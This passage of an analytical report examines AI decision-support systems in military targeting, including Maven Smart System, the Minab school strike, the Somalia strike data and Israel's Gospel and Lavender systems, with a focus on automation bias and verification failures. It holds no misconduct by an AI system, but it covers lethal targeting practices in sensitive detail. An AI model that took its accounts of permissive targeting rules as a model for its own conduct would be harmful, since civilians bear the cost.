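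These counts show how many people use MSS, but not how many have qualified on it, on which version, or how long ago. CSIS covers the system's functions, suppliers, budget and oversight in some detail but doesn't describe any user course, certificate or refresher training. The armed forces may well run all three, but someone outside the Pentagon cannot tell from these accounts whether an analyst who learned MSS in 2024 has had to requalify since.

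Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect good interfaces, together with training and certification programmes, to at least partly address automation bias, and they call retraining both algorithms and people essential. They also describe a form of automation bias in which officers check less because they assume the system "already cross-checks everything". This is a particular concern for MSS because the system is designed to combine sources.

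Confidence scores are a poor substitute for an officer's own checks. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, an image classifier can be wrong with high confidence, and engineers generally lack tools that warn operators when an output is more likely to be wrong. An analyst who has learned to check only low-confidence outputs would miss these high-confidence errors.

Their main recommendations are to open up the military's data, copy the corps's methods elsewhere and deploy more such systems to command centres during real operations. They expect these deployments to produce experienced users faster. That is probably right, and real operations also contain surprises that no instructor would think of. But targeting staff who learn this way make their beginners' mistakes on real targets and may never discover them. Somebody on a training range knows what was really under the camouflage netting,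 but after a strike the staff may not find out for months, if at all.

In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that MSS become a programme of record, a formal acquisition programme with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. He moved its oversight to CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, within 30 days. CSET's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) points to the haste of the change. A settled budget could pay for recurrent training. CDAO is well placed to follow the Pentagon's advice on testing AI systems with their users, because it wrote that advice. But the order, as CSIS describes it, concerns investment and integration.

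### Five times as many targets

Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a 2026 book on Project Maven, gives the most detailed account of how the newer versions affect the pace of work. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), she says MSS could process about 1,000 targets a day before engineers added language models and about 5,000 afterwards. An anonymous official in her book also reports a fivefold gain in speed from language models. Both figures come through Manson and may have the same origin, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

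The figures measure how many targets the system can process, not how many targets people can check. With the same reviewers, each target would get a fifth of the time. To keep the old review time per target, the staff would have to either hire five times as many reviewers, which would cancel much of the manpower savings that made the system attractive, or leave 4,000 targets unchecked and therefore unapproved.

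US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson put the total at more than 12,000 by early April. Her reporting indicates that US forces used MSS with both computer vision and Claude, Anthropic's language model. Central Command confirmed only that it used a variety of AI tools. Manson added that AI may not explain the number of strikes, since a force with enough aircraft and a target list prepared in advance can also hit many targets in a day.

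Manson also describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but came round to it, and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets came up. He had little insight into why the software had flagged them. In her account, the process has become so fast that the ability to verify its output is quietly eroding.

The story may show automation bias, or it may show a man overcoming his earlier algorithm aversion with experience. Accepting 50 suggestions in a row is no mistake if they were all correct. To tell which it was, one would need to know how many suggestions were wrong, whether the man rejected those, and whether "accept" sent a target towards a strike or passed it to a colleague for a proper look. Manson's account does not include these details.

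Even so, it is worrying that the user does not know why the system makes its suggestions. Someone who can see the reasons for a suggestion can notice a bad one. Without them, he can rely only on the system's record, which applies only to the version that produced it. If an update introduced a new kind of mistake, his clicking would look the same. An instructor could test whether he notices mistakes by planting a few wrong suggestions in an ordinary training session. This would take an afternoon and give his commander much better evidence than the anecdote.

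### A new language model is a new colleague to learn

Claude, the language model in MSS, may soon be removed. In 2026 the Pentagon wanted a contract allowing "any lawful use" of Claude, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, which obliges contractors to remove Claude from products used in their Pentagon work. President Trump also ordered all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic went to court, and the results were mixed when CSIS wrote in mid-2026.

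By then, SpaceX, OpenAI and Google had agreed to provide their technology on classified networks, but CSIS considered it unclear which of their models, if any, would reach MSS. The Pentagon had therefore ordered a replacement before any successor was publicly confirmed. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that connecting a model to classified systems takes a lot of work and promised that the department would never again depend on a single model.

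Palantir says its software works with many models. That helps engineers switch models, but analysts have built habits around the old one. They know which questions it answers badly, how it phrases a guess, and when its summaries leave out the date of an image. Some of that knowledge will be useless or misleading with a different model.

A hypothetical example shows how a more accurate model can produce worse results at first. The old model gets 6 of 100 questions wrong. Analysts have learned to spot 5 of these mistakes, so they miss 1. The new model gets 4 wrong, but 3 of these mistakes are of a kind the analysts have never seen. If they catch the familiar mistake and miss the other 3, then 3 errors reach the target folder instead of 1. Someone comparing only the models' scores would have recommended the switch, and it might well pay off after the analysts have had some practice.

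MSS makes this harder because users can build on the model themselves. CSIS describes a tool called Maven Logic that lets people who don't write code create, test and release functions that run on a language model. A function that one headquarters built around Claude to sort reports by urgency, for instance, may sort them differently with another model. By the time the model is replaced, the function's author may have left, and the officers who use the sorted list may not know that a language model produces it. Whoever replaces the model would need a register of these functions, a test of each one and a way to reach its users.

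If the Pentagon does run several models side by side, two analysts could put the same question to MSS and get different answers. That could be useful, since a disagreement would prompt someone to check. But the analysts would have to know which model had answered, and general training on "the system" would no longer help them much. The Pentagon's current test manual excludes generative AI, so its binding procedures would not address this problem.

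### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

Because Maven speeds up targeting and its users may check too little, it could increase civilian deaths. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined whether civilian deaths rose in Somalia after Maven's recognition models came into use there in December 2017, years before the corps adopted MSS. He published the analysis in November 2026 with Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, and The Intercept ran it as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*.

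Airwars compared alleged US strikes in the two years before that month with those in the two years after. The figures below come from *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), in which the website Bot Mutiny summarizes the article without having examined Airwars' records. Deaths per strike are the number of deaths divided by the number of strikes.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
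|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes in which civilians were reportedly killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, but most of the increase came with the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the extra strikes account for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths and the higher toll per strike for about 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from about 9 in 64 to at least 31 in 153, but with so few strikes, chance could produce a difference of that size.

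Maven might still have contributed to the number of strikes, since its purpose was to find more targets faster. But shortly before it arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the requirement that commanders be nearly certain that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Officers lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. The Intercept (2019) had already reported that attacks had at least tripled under Trump and linked the harm to looser rules of engagement; its argument did not mention AI. Either Maven or the policy change could account for the whole increase, and comparing the two-year periods cannot separate their effects.

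The death toll is in dispute. US Africa Command maintained in early 2020 that more than a decade of strikes and raids in Somalia had caused only two civilian casualties, a woman and a child hit in April 2018, according to The Intercept (2020). In internal documents, the command had tracked reports of at least 18 civilians killed or wounded in the first half of 2019, but it did not accept them as confirmed. Airwars counts credible local reports that the military rejects, so its figures may be closer to the truth or may include errors. A comparison over time is also reliable only if reporting was equally good in both periods.

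Palantir answered questions about the analysis by calling Maven's technology critical to deterrence and to protecting civilians in war. It offered no figures on Somalia. Bot Mutiny notes that the article contains no response from the Pentagon.

Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, but he does not claim that it caused the deaths. The data support his conclusion. They also provide no evidence that Maven increased harm or made targeting less accurate.

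To blame over-reliance, an investigator would have to show that Maven flagged the target in a particular strike, that the flag was wrong, and that an operator accepted it although a reasonable check would have exposed the mistake. The number of strikes that Maven aided is classified, so the investigator could not get past the first step. Manson reports that early Maven models detected fewer than 30 per cent of objects correctly in new terrain, and at times fewer than 10 per cent. But engineers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of footage from Somalia, so they may have done better there. An operator who sees a tool fail that often may also stop using it, in which case the result would have been too little reliance.

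During the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat, who lost an arm, later told NPR that he and two friends, both killed, were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but people misjudged who was in it. In that case, a course on the model's detection errors would not have helped the commander, who needed practice in considering what a detection leaves unknown, such as who is in a vehicle.

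Drawing such lessons requires knowing which strikes involved the software. In February 2024, a US airstrike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. An official said at the time that the strikes used AI targeting, and the military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally. Yet a spokesperson told Airwars (2026) that the military has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific strikes. If that is literally true, instructors cannot collect the cases in which operators accepted a wrong suggestion, and nobody can check whether a new version or course has made such cases rarer. Maven takes a target from detection to strike order on one screen, so it ought to be able to record who saw each label, which version produced it, and what they did with it.

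## The Minab school strike: expecting the system to catch old intelligence

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, southern Iran, while classes were in session. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry blame several failures, including over-reliance on Maven Smart System (MSS), the AI-DSS that US commands use for targeting. They say some staff expected MSS to warn them if the intelligence behind a target was out of date, but the software seems to have had no such function. The officials do not describe anyone believing a wrong label on a drone image.

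### How a school stayed on a list of military targets

The school, Shajareh Tayyebeh, stood on land that had belonged to a naval unit of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. According to Just Security, the building was physically separate from the base by 2016, with a fence, three public entrances and no watchtowers. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* reports that a commercial satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The IRGC still had an installation fewer than 100 yards away, so a database entry for the whole compound could be wrong about the school even if it correctly described the base.

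In 2019, almost seven years before the strike, a US intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital system. That system wasn't connected to the main intelligence database the military uses to develop targets, so the people who later used the database couldn't see the note. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* adds that the building came up for review again in later years, but nobody updated the main database. Each target in the database has a number, and military agencies and commands are responsible for maintaining the intelligence behind it, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*.

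In early 2026 planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. IRGC naval sites ranked high because they could threaten shipping in the Persian Gulf. Diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the operation, leaving staff only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets, according to The New Indian Express. The Defense Intelligence Agency still coded the school as part of the base. Officers at US Central Command reportedly set the strike coordinates without checking that coding against current images.

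The site was entered into MSS with the other candidates and was among the targets recommended for the first day. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeteers, lawyers and commanders reviewed it, and confidence that it was a military site remained high throughout.

Five groups of reviewers offer less protection when they all start from the same database entry, because they are not independent. A lawyer relying on that entry can correctly conclude that an IRGC naval facility is a lawful target without ever learning that the building is a school. If the groups were independent and each had an even chance of noticing the mistake, it would get past all five only about 3 times in 100.

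According to NDTV, the New York Times reported in June that the targeting staff had worked from seven-year-old satellite images in which no school appeared. But an image of that age would date from about 2019, when the painted walls and the pitch were already visible from space. The image may have been older than reported or not sharp enough. Or officials may have looked at a school and failed to recognise it because they expected a barracks. In that case, a newer image might not have saved the children, and the staff needed practice in recognising civilian use at sites that the database lists as military.

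### The death toll

Minab's general prosecutor gave a final toll of 156 in early April: 120 students (73 boys and 47 girls), 26 teachers, seven parents, the unborn child of a pregnant teacher, a bus driver and a technician at a nearby clinic (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). Drop Site News, which interviewed teachers, parents and rescuers, also reports at least 156 dead, including 120 children, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026).

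Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. The prosecutor's figure of 120 is for students, so the difference could be children who did not attend the school, though neither source explains it.

Earlier totals were higher. Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel (2026), in *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, reported at least 165 dead in mid-March. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, gave at least 168 two weeks later, and Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, gave over 170 in May. Although the prosecutor works for a government at war with the United States, his figure is probably the best available because it is lower than these, comes with a full breakdown and matches Drop Site's count.

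### What officials told Bloomberg

In September 2026 Bloomberg published an investigation based on anonymous accounts from more than two dozen current and former US officials. The officials described a "cascade of preventable failures": old intelligence, too little time, cuts to the teams that protect civilians, and too much reliance on AI. They said some staff at Central Command had expected MSS to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence about potential targets. It remains unclear why the staff expected this.

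The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so outsiders cannot check these statements against it. Several of the two dozen sources may be describing the same draft report, and some may have reasons to prefer one cause over another. An official who approved the staff cuts or an officer who used the software would probably rather blame the other cause. The press accounts also leave out how many people held the mistaken belief and what jobs they did.

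Palantir told Bloomberg that the data in the system, and the job of finding flaws in the intelligence, were not its responsibility. It added that no evidence pointed to a failure of its software. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government was primarily responsible for data quality. They added that users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contract specifies.

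That is plausible for MSS, since a user who sees satellite images, intercepts and database entries on one map could reasonably assume that something has compared them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe this assumption as a form of automation bias. Few analysts will read the contract that would correct it, so a training course or the display has to correct it instead.

### No warning from a check that did not exist

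If the officials are right, the mistake at Minab resembles an omission error, in which people miss a problem because the system did not flag it. The staff had an old entry in front of them and took the absence of a warning as a sign that the entry was sound.

The strike also involved some commission error, which means accepting a wrong recommendation, because the site was on the recommended list. But the recommendation made sense if the entry was true, since the planners wanted to hit IRGC naval sites near the Strait of Hormuz. A reviewer could have questioned the ranking, the choice of weapon and the timing and found nothing wrong, because the mistake was in a fact that everybody took for granted.

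The Minab strike also differs from the usual omission error. In the typical experiment, an alarm works most of the time and sometimes fails, so people have some reason to relax when it stays quiet. At Minab there was apparently no alarm for old intelligence.

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 1,000 target entries are out of date. If the software catches 16 of them, only 4 of the 984 entries without a warning are outdated. If the software does not check at all, all 20 remain, with no warnings. An entry without a warning looks the same in both cases, so staff who wrongly believe the software is checking will expect 4 outdated entries when there are 20.

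Teaching people how accurate the system is would not correct this belief. An analyst might know how often the vision model mislabels trucks in snow, and trust it accordingly, yet wrongly assume that something checks the age of database entries. Operators therefore need to know which tasks a system performs before they can judge how well it performs them. The 2023 Political Declaration calls for training on a system's capabilities and limitations, and a missing check is a limitation. Courses can easily omit it, though, because instructors tend to teach the functions a system has.

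### What might have exposed the mistake

An afternoon's training could have uncovered the belief that MSS would catch old intelligence. Before an exercise, each member of the targeting staff would write down which checks they thought MSS made on a target, and an engineer would mark the answers. The instructor would then add an outdated entry that listed a clinic as the base it used to be. When the target reached the final list without a warning, the staff would learn that MSS did not check for such changes. Lawyers and commanders would have to take part too, since they also relied on the entry. The press accounts don't say whether Central Command held any exercise of this kind.

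The display could show "not checked" separately from "no problem found". A blank space can mean either, and a hurried reader will usually assume that no problem was found. The display could also label each target with the age of its evidence.

But the choice of date matters. If people reviewed the school after 2019 and left its classification alone, a field showing the last review could have made the entry look fresh. The useful date is that of the newest image or report that supports the classification. A reviewer who saw "military facility, based on evidence from 2012" would have had a reason to ask for a new picture. (The year is invented, because nobody has published how MSS displayed the Minab entry.)

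A procedure could have caught the mistake even if the staff still believed in the check. Commanders could require a named person to compare each fixed target with a recent image and with public sources before it goes on the final list. The school had been online for years, so even a short search might have found it. But people need time to follow such a rule, and the staff preparing this operation may not have had enough.

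### Bad data, haste and staff cuts

Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* presents the case against blaming the software. Former military leaders told Semafor that the compound would have been a deliberate target, probably from a list the United States had compiled over decades. AI mostly helps find unknown or moving targets. Military lawyers review the list, people recheck targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and a target identified as a school would have come off the list.

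This describes how the process normally works and doesn't establish that every step took place before Minab. It also doesn't rule out over-reliance, since someone who adds a target by hand may still expect software to catch an error in it. But Semafor's sources are right that the database mattered more than MSS. If someone had copied the 2019 note into the main database, staff would probably have taken the school off the list, whatever they thought of their software.

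Old intelligence was already a problem before MSS. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting who had called in thousands of strikes, told The Intercept (2026) that relying on outdated imagery was common, but he still called the attack a failure of fundamental targeting doctrine.

Some people at the Pentagon seem to have known about the risk. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that senior officials ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence on targets in Iran. If so, the analysts' beliefs about MSS explain less than they seem to, because better training for analysts would not have helped if their superiors overruled requests to check the intelligence. Those superiors may also have expected the software to find the worst cases, but no public account provides evidence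 for that.

Haste explains part of the failure. According to Zee News, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets in earlier conflicts, and MSS cut much of this work to minutes. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, noted that the school was on a list of planned targets in a war that the United States chose to start. The planners were not under fire, so they could have asked for another week.

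Witnesses gave Congress a similar warning at a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, saying that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Critics were concerned that AI could select targets faster than people can confirm what those targets are.

Minab fits this warning only in part. The last few days before the strike were rushed, but anyone with access to both systems could have corrected the entry without time pressure at any point after 2019. A slower campaign would have given the staff another chance to find the school, but they might still have missed it. To verify targets quickly in a war, an armed force has to keep its database current beforehand, when the work seems less urgent.

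Former officials interviewed for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) said the systems largely worked as programmed, but the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said the military was using the systems mainly to produce as many valuable targets as possible. A headquarters that judges itself by how many targets it produces has little reason to reward someone for removing one from the list.

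Cuts to civilian-harm mitigation teams removed people whose job was to raise such doubts. These specialists map where civilians live and work, estimate who may be present and suggest ways to strike that are less dangerous to them. US forces had improved their targeting in recent years by drawing on several intelligence sources and confirming that a target was military before approving it, according to Human Rights Watch (2026).

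Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and the team at Central Command shrank from ten people to one. Former personnel told ProPublica that Central Command refilled "a handful" of the posts for the Iran campaign. On 13 May the Pentagon's inspector general reported a systematic failure to carry out the department's civilian-harm programme, according to ScheerPost (2026).

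No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site. The rules did not require a review, so even a full team might have missed the site, but having so few staff for so many targets made a review much less likely. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets, to look at a recent image and search for the address, would take about 167 hours. That is 21 working days for one person, or just over two for ten people. Ten minutes might well have been enough to identify a school with a painted football pitch, though not a secret laboratory in an ordinary office block.

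Over-reliance is the hardest of these causes to establish, because investigators would have to show that somebody skipped a check because they thought MSS had done it. If the staff had no time to check anyway, their trust in the software made them more comfortable with the decision but did not change it. The old entry, the haste and the missing review are better documented, and together they would have been enough to cause the strike. The mistaken belief that MSS had checked could still have made things worse, since staff who knew that nobody was checking would have had a stronger reason to ask for more time.

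### The UN findings and the American response

On 7 March President Trump blamed Iran for the strike. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that weapons analysts had identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile that neither Iran nor Israel has. The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that preliminary findings had "correlated" the strike with US forces. In June Trump said that nobody had deliberately targeted the school, and in July he told Fox News that he doubted anyone could ever say what happened.

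In September a UN-backed fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. It found that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". The mission reached a similar conclusion about another strike that day, which killed 22 people in Lamerd. Its report is not binding, but courts could use it later, according to Hindustan Times. A White House spokeswoman responded that the UN Human Rights Council had accomplished nothing for human rights and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

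Under the mission's standard of doing everything feasible, it is a weak excuse that the staff expected software to check. It was feasible to look at a current image of a fixed site, even if the timetable made it inconvenient.

Members of Congress say the general who led the inquiry submitted a first version in April and that Central Command then held on to it, Egypt Independent reports. By October the inquiry had been nearly complete for several months, but Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said the investigation was still going on. The House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, and the Senate's draft also seeks its release.

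In November the House voted 211 to 204 to send an impeachment resolution against Hegseth to committee, which stalled it (Al-Aqidi, *New US Congress must demand a clear strategy on Iran*). One article of the resolution concerned the cuts to civilian protection and the Minab strike. News coverage up to early December gives no sign that the Pentagon has published the report.

Central Command held a symposium on civilian harm in October, so it may be sharing some lessons internally. But without the report, allies that use MSS cannot easily find out which of their own officers' assumptions to test.

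### After Palantir added the check

Palantir changed the software before the Pentagon published anything. According to a person familiar with the matter, MSS can now "re-review underlying intelligence", look for facts that would disqualify a target, and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. The same person says it has already found some anomalies. Nobody has published how many it found, how many it missed or how many were false alarms.

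So the belief that the system catches old intelligence, which was apparently wrong in February, may now be partly right. Whether this makes strikes safer depends on how well the software checks and whether people keep checking for themselves. The invented example of 1,000 entries, 20 of them out of date, can illustrate this if we assume that staff who check find half of the outdated entries the software misses.

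| What the software does | Outdated entries left if staff keep checking | Outdated entries left if staff stop checking |
|---|---|---|
| Does not check | 10 | 20 |
| Finds 6 of 20 | 7 | 14 |
| Finds 16 of 20 | 2 | 4 |

The worst result comes when staff stop checking because they believe in a software check that does not exist. A weak check can also do harm, since 14 outdated entries remain if staff rely on it alone, compared with 10 if they work without it. With the strong check, fewer than 10 remain even if staff stop looking. A commander short of people might then reasonably move some of them to other work, but only after testing the software on entries known to be outdated.

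The table is slightly optimistic because it is based on the assumption that people find the software's misses as easily as any other error. In practice, people and the software may miss the same entries, for instance when the only evidence of a change is in a system that neither can search. The 2019 note was in such a system. If that system is still unconnected, the new function cannot read the note either, though it might detect the football pitch in a satellite image.

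Users of MSS therefore need new training even if their screens look the same as before. Those who learned after Minab that the software does not check for old intelligence need to know that it now does, and those who have heard only that Palantir fixed the problem need to know which sources the new function searches.

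## Israel's targeting systems: reports from Gaza and an experiment with soldiers

Before the Minab strike, American staff reportedly believed in a software check that did not exist. In Gaza, by contrast, Israeli officers reportedly knew that one of their AI-DSS was wrong about one time in ten, and still approved its targets after about 20 seconds each. These claims come from anonymous intelligence sources, whose account the Israeli military disputes. But when researchers later tested Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system, participants were less willing to approve a strike recommended by software than one recommended by a human officer.

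### What Gospel and Lavender recommend

Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) mainly recommends places to strike, while Lavender recommends people. The Washington Post described both in a December 2024 investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, for which it interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. Gospel uses hundreds of algorithms to search intercepted communications, satellite images and social networks, and returns the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other military targets. One algorithm searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide its digging when it buried rockets. An intelligence analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the "target bank", the military's stock of targets.

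Lavender scores people by how likely they are to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and its scores feed into Gospel. A person's score rises if they share a WhatsApp group with a known militant, appear in Hamas files, or often change phone numbers and addresses. A journalist, a cousin or a plumber could share a WhatsApp group with a militant without being one.

The war probably made a change of address a weaker sign of militancy. On 13 October 2023 the army told 1.1 million people to leave northern Gaza, and the UN later estimated that 1.7 million people, most of the population, had been displaced. The military had developed Lavender in 2020, when sudden moves were more unusual. Unless engineers adjusted the model, obeying an evacuation order could have made someone look more like a militant. A rule that tied retraining to software updates would not have covered this change either.

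Another system, Where's Daddy?, reportedly tracks the people Lavender has identified and alerts the military when they return home, often to their families, according to The Conversation.

Before the war, analysts had to confirm a target with at least two independent sources and keep the information current. A senior officer and a military lawyer then validated it. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said analysts used to produce 50 targets in Gaza a year and the machine generated 100 a day. By his figures, the number of new targets to review rose from about one a week to one every 14 minutes.

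### Twenty seconds and one error in ten

The claim about 20-second checks comes from Yuval Abraham, an Israeli journalist who revealed Lavender in April 2024 in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister publication, Local Call. In the passage that Longreads (2024) quotes, he writes that early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check thoroughly why the machine had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp", looking just long enough to make sure the target was male. They did so even though the system was known to make errors in about 10 per cent of cases and sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to a militant group.

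Checking a target's sex catches few of the people Lavender marks wrongly. If Lavender marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 10 of those 100 are women, the check removes the 10 women and leaves the 90 wrongly marked men. An analyst who did what the unit asked could still approve all 90.

The Post gives a wider range of review times, from three minutes to five hours per target, but its sources also said that checks were reduced or skipped. Two people said that at the start of the war the military reduced the pieces of human intelligence needed to confirm a Lavender prediction from two to one. A soldier said that some troops in the Gaza division who were poorly trained in the technology attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions. Another source said that at times the only corroboration required was that the target was male, and that "they sometimes cut all the work."

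The two investigations agree about the check on the target's sex but not about the time taken. The times may differ because practice varied between units and from week to week. Some people may also have spoken to both outlets, which would make the agreement weaker evidence.

The soldier's remark about poor training is the most direct evidence from Gaza on this subject, but it is one person's judgement and includes no details of what the course covered. Better training might have taught those troops to distrust an unconfirmed score, but it would not have restored the earlier requirement for a second source.

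A shortage of staff does not fully explain the 20-second checks either. Lavender marked tens of thousands of Palestinians, according to a copy of Abraham's investigation in the AI Incident Database. The Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock. If the list had 30,000 names and 100 soldiers were on duty at any time, all vetting people on it, they could finish in less than two hours at 20 seconds per person. At an hour per person, they would need twelve and a half days, and at five hours, about two months. Many of the 300 had other work, so the real times would be longer, but somebody still had to decide how long each check should take, and there were many options between 20 seconds and five hours.

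### What the military denies

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied having any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes and said its rules require analysts to conduct "independent examinations" of targets, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. It had earlier acknowledged using automatic tools to produce targets quickly. The IDF told the Post that an officer must approve any recommendation and that the tools had, if anything, reduced collateral damage and made the human-led process more accurate.

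The military also describes Lavender more modestly than its critics do, as a general-purpose database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence, according to Sharma's summary in the Journal of Defence Studies. Three people told the Post that it scores individuals. A database can do both, and how an analyst uses the result matters more than the label.

Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF, told SIGNAL Media that commanders may disregard Gospel's recommendations. He described a team of experts who weigh the intelligence, the risks, the military reward and the legality of an attack. Mimran took part in such deliberations, so he knows how the process is supposed to work. He also expressed reservations about the software, telling the Post that AI had transformed the pace of the work but not, he thought, its quality.

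Most of the IDF's reply concerns its rules, whereas Abraham's sources describe what people did. Both accounts could be accurate if units broke the rules or if an "independent examination" could be very short. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also finds the accounts partly compatible and asks whether anyone analysed a target again between the machine's initial analysis and the strike. An officer's signature doesn't show whether this happened, since the officer would sign whether the review took 20 seconds or five hours.

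The military could answer much of the criticism with figures on review times, the share of recommendations analysts rejected, and errors found after strikes. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* reports that the military had not replied to detailed questions sent in May 2024.

### Operators who defer and commanders who permit

An analyst over-relies on Lavender when they trust a score more than Lavender's record justifies. A commander can also know the error rate and decide that the errors are acceptable. In both cases an approval takes 20 seconds and the same people die, but a course on automation bias would address only the analyst's mistake.

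Much of the reporting points to decisions by commanders. +972 Magazine's *'A mass assassination factory'* draws on interviews by +972 and Local Call with seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. One said that after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 a senior officer told his subordinates to kill as many Hamas operatives as possible, and that the military greatly relaxed its criteria for harming civilians. To save time, units sometimes fired at a wide area identified from a phone signal when a little more work would have narrowed it down. Target files included the number of civilians an attack would probably kill. Sources said that in one case the command knowingly approved the deaths of hundreds in an attempt to kill one Hamas commander.

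The permitted number of civilian deaths also rose for ordinary targets. Mimran said that in 2014 the IDF accepted one civilian death for a high-level militant. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli human rights organisation, cites soldiers' testimonies that in this war it accepted about 15 for a low-level militant. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* adds that officials loosened the criteria for who could be killed at home. Looser criteria allow strikes on people when there is less evidence against them or less reason to attack them, however they are identified.

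Some of the destruction had little to do with operators' trust in a score. It followed from a policy of attacking "power targets", a category that includes high-rises and public buildings, and analysts would have had no say in that policy even if their trust in Gospel had been perfectly calibrated. By the army's count, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets in the first five days were power targets. Sources said the attacks on them were meant to put pressure on Hamas through civilians. The air force's chief of staff said every one had a legitimate military target.

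The influence of commanders is harder to separate from that of software when someone has built a permissive rule into a tool. One soldier told the Post about a program that estimated how many civilians remained around about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. It divided the number of people in a district, inferred from phones connected to a nearby cell tower, by the number who normally lived there. If the result was 25 per cent or less, a light turned green and the case could go to a commander.

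In a district of 1,000 residents, 250 connected phones would give a green light. But if half the people still there were children without phones or adults with flat batteries, 500 people would remain, twice the limit. The soldier said he was stunned by how crude this was. He understood the tool's weakness, as a training course would aim to ensure, but his unit was still under orders to use it.

| Reported practice | Who controls it | What could change it |
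|---|---|---|
| Attacks with no corroboration of Lavender | Soldiers and their immediate superiors | Training, if orders also require corroboration |
| Checks of about 20 seconds | Analysts, within the time and rules they are given | A minimum standard for review, then practice |
| One piece of human intelligence instead of two | Senior commanders | A change of rule |
| About 15 civilian deaths for a junior militant | Senior commanders | A change of rule |
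| A green light based on phone counts | Commanders and the tool's designers | A better estimate and a stricter threshold |

### Fewer linguists and unlabelled reports

Staffing decisions before the war had also made the software harder to check. Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, reorganised around data under Yossi Sariel, who took command in February 2021. In a book written under a pen name, he had called for AI to "blast open" the "human bottleneck" in producing targets. According to the Post, the unit cut Arabic specialists, and by October 2023 about 60 per cent of its staff worked in engineering and technology, twice the share a decade earlier.

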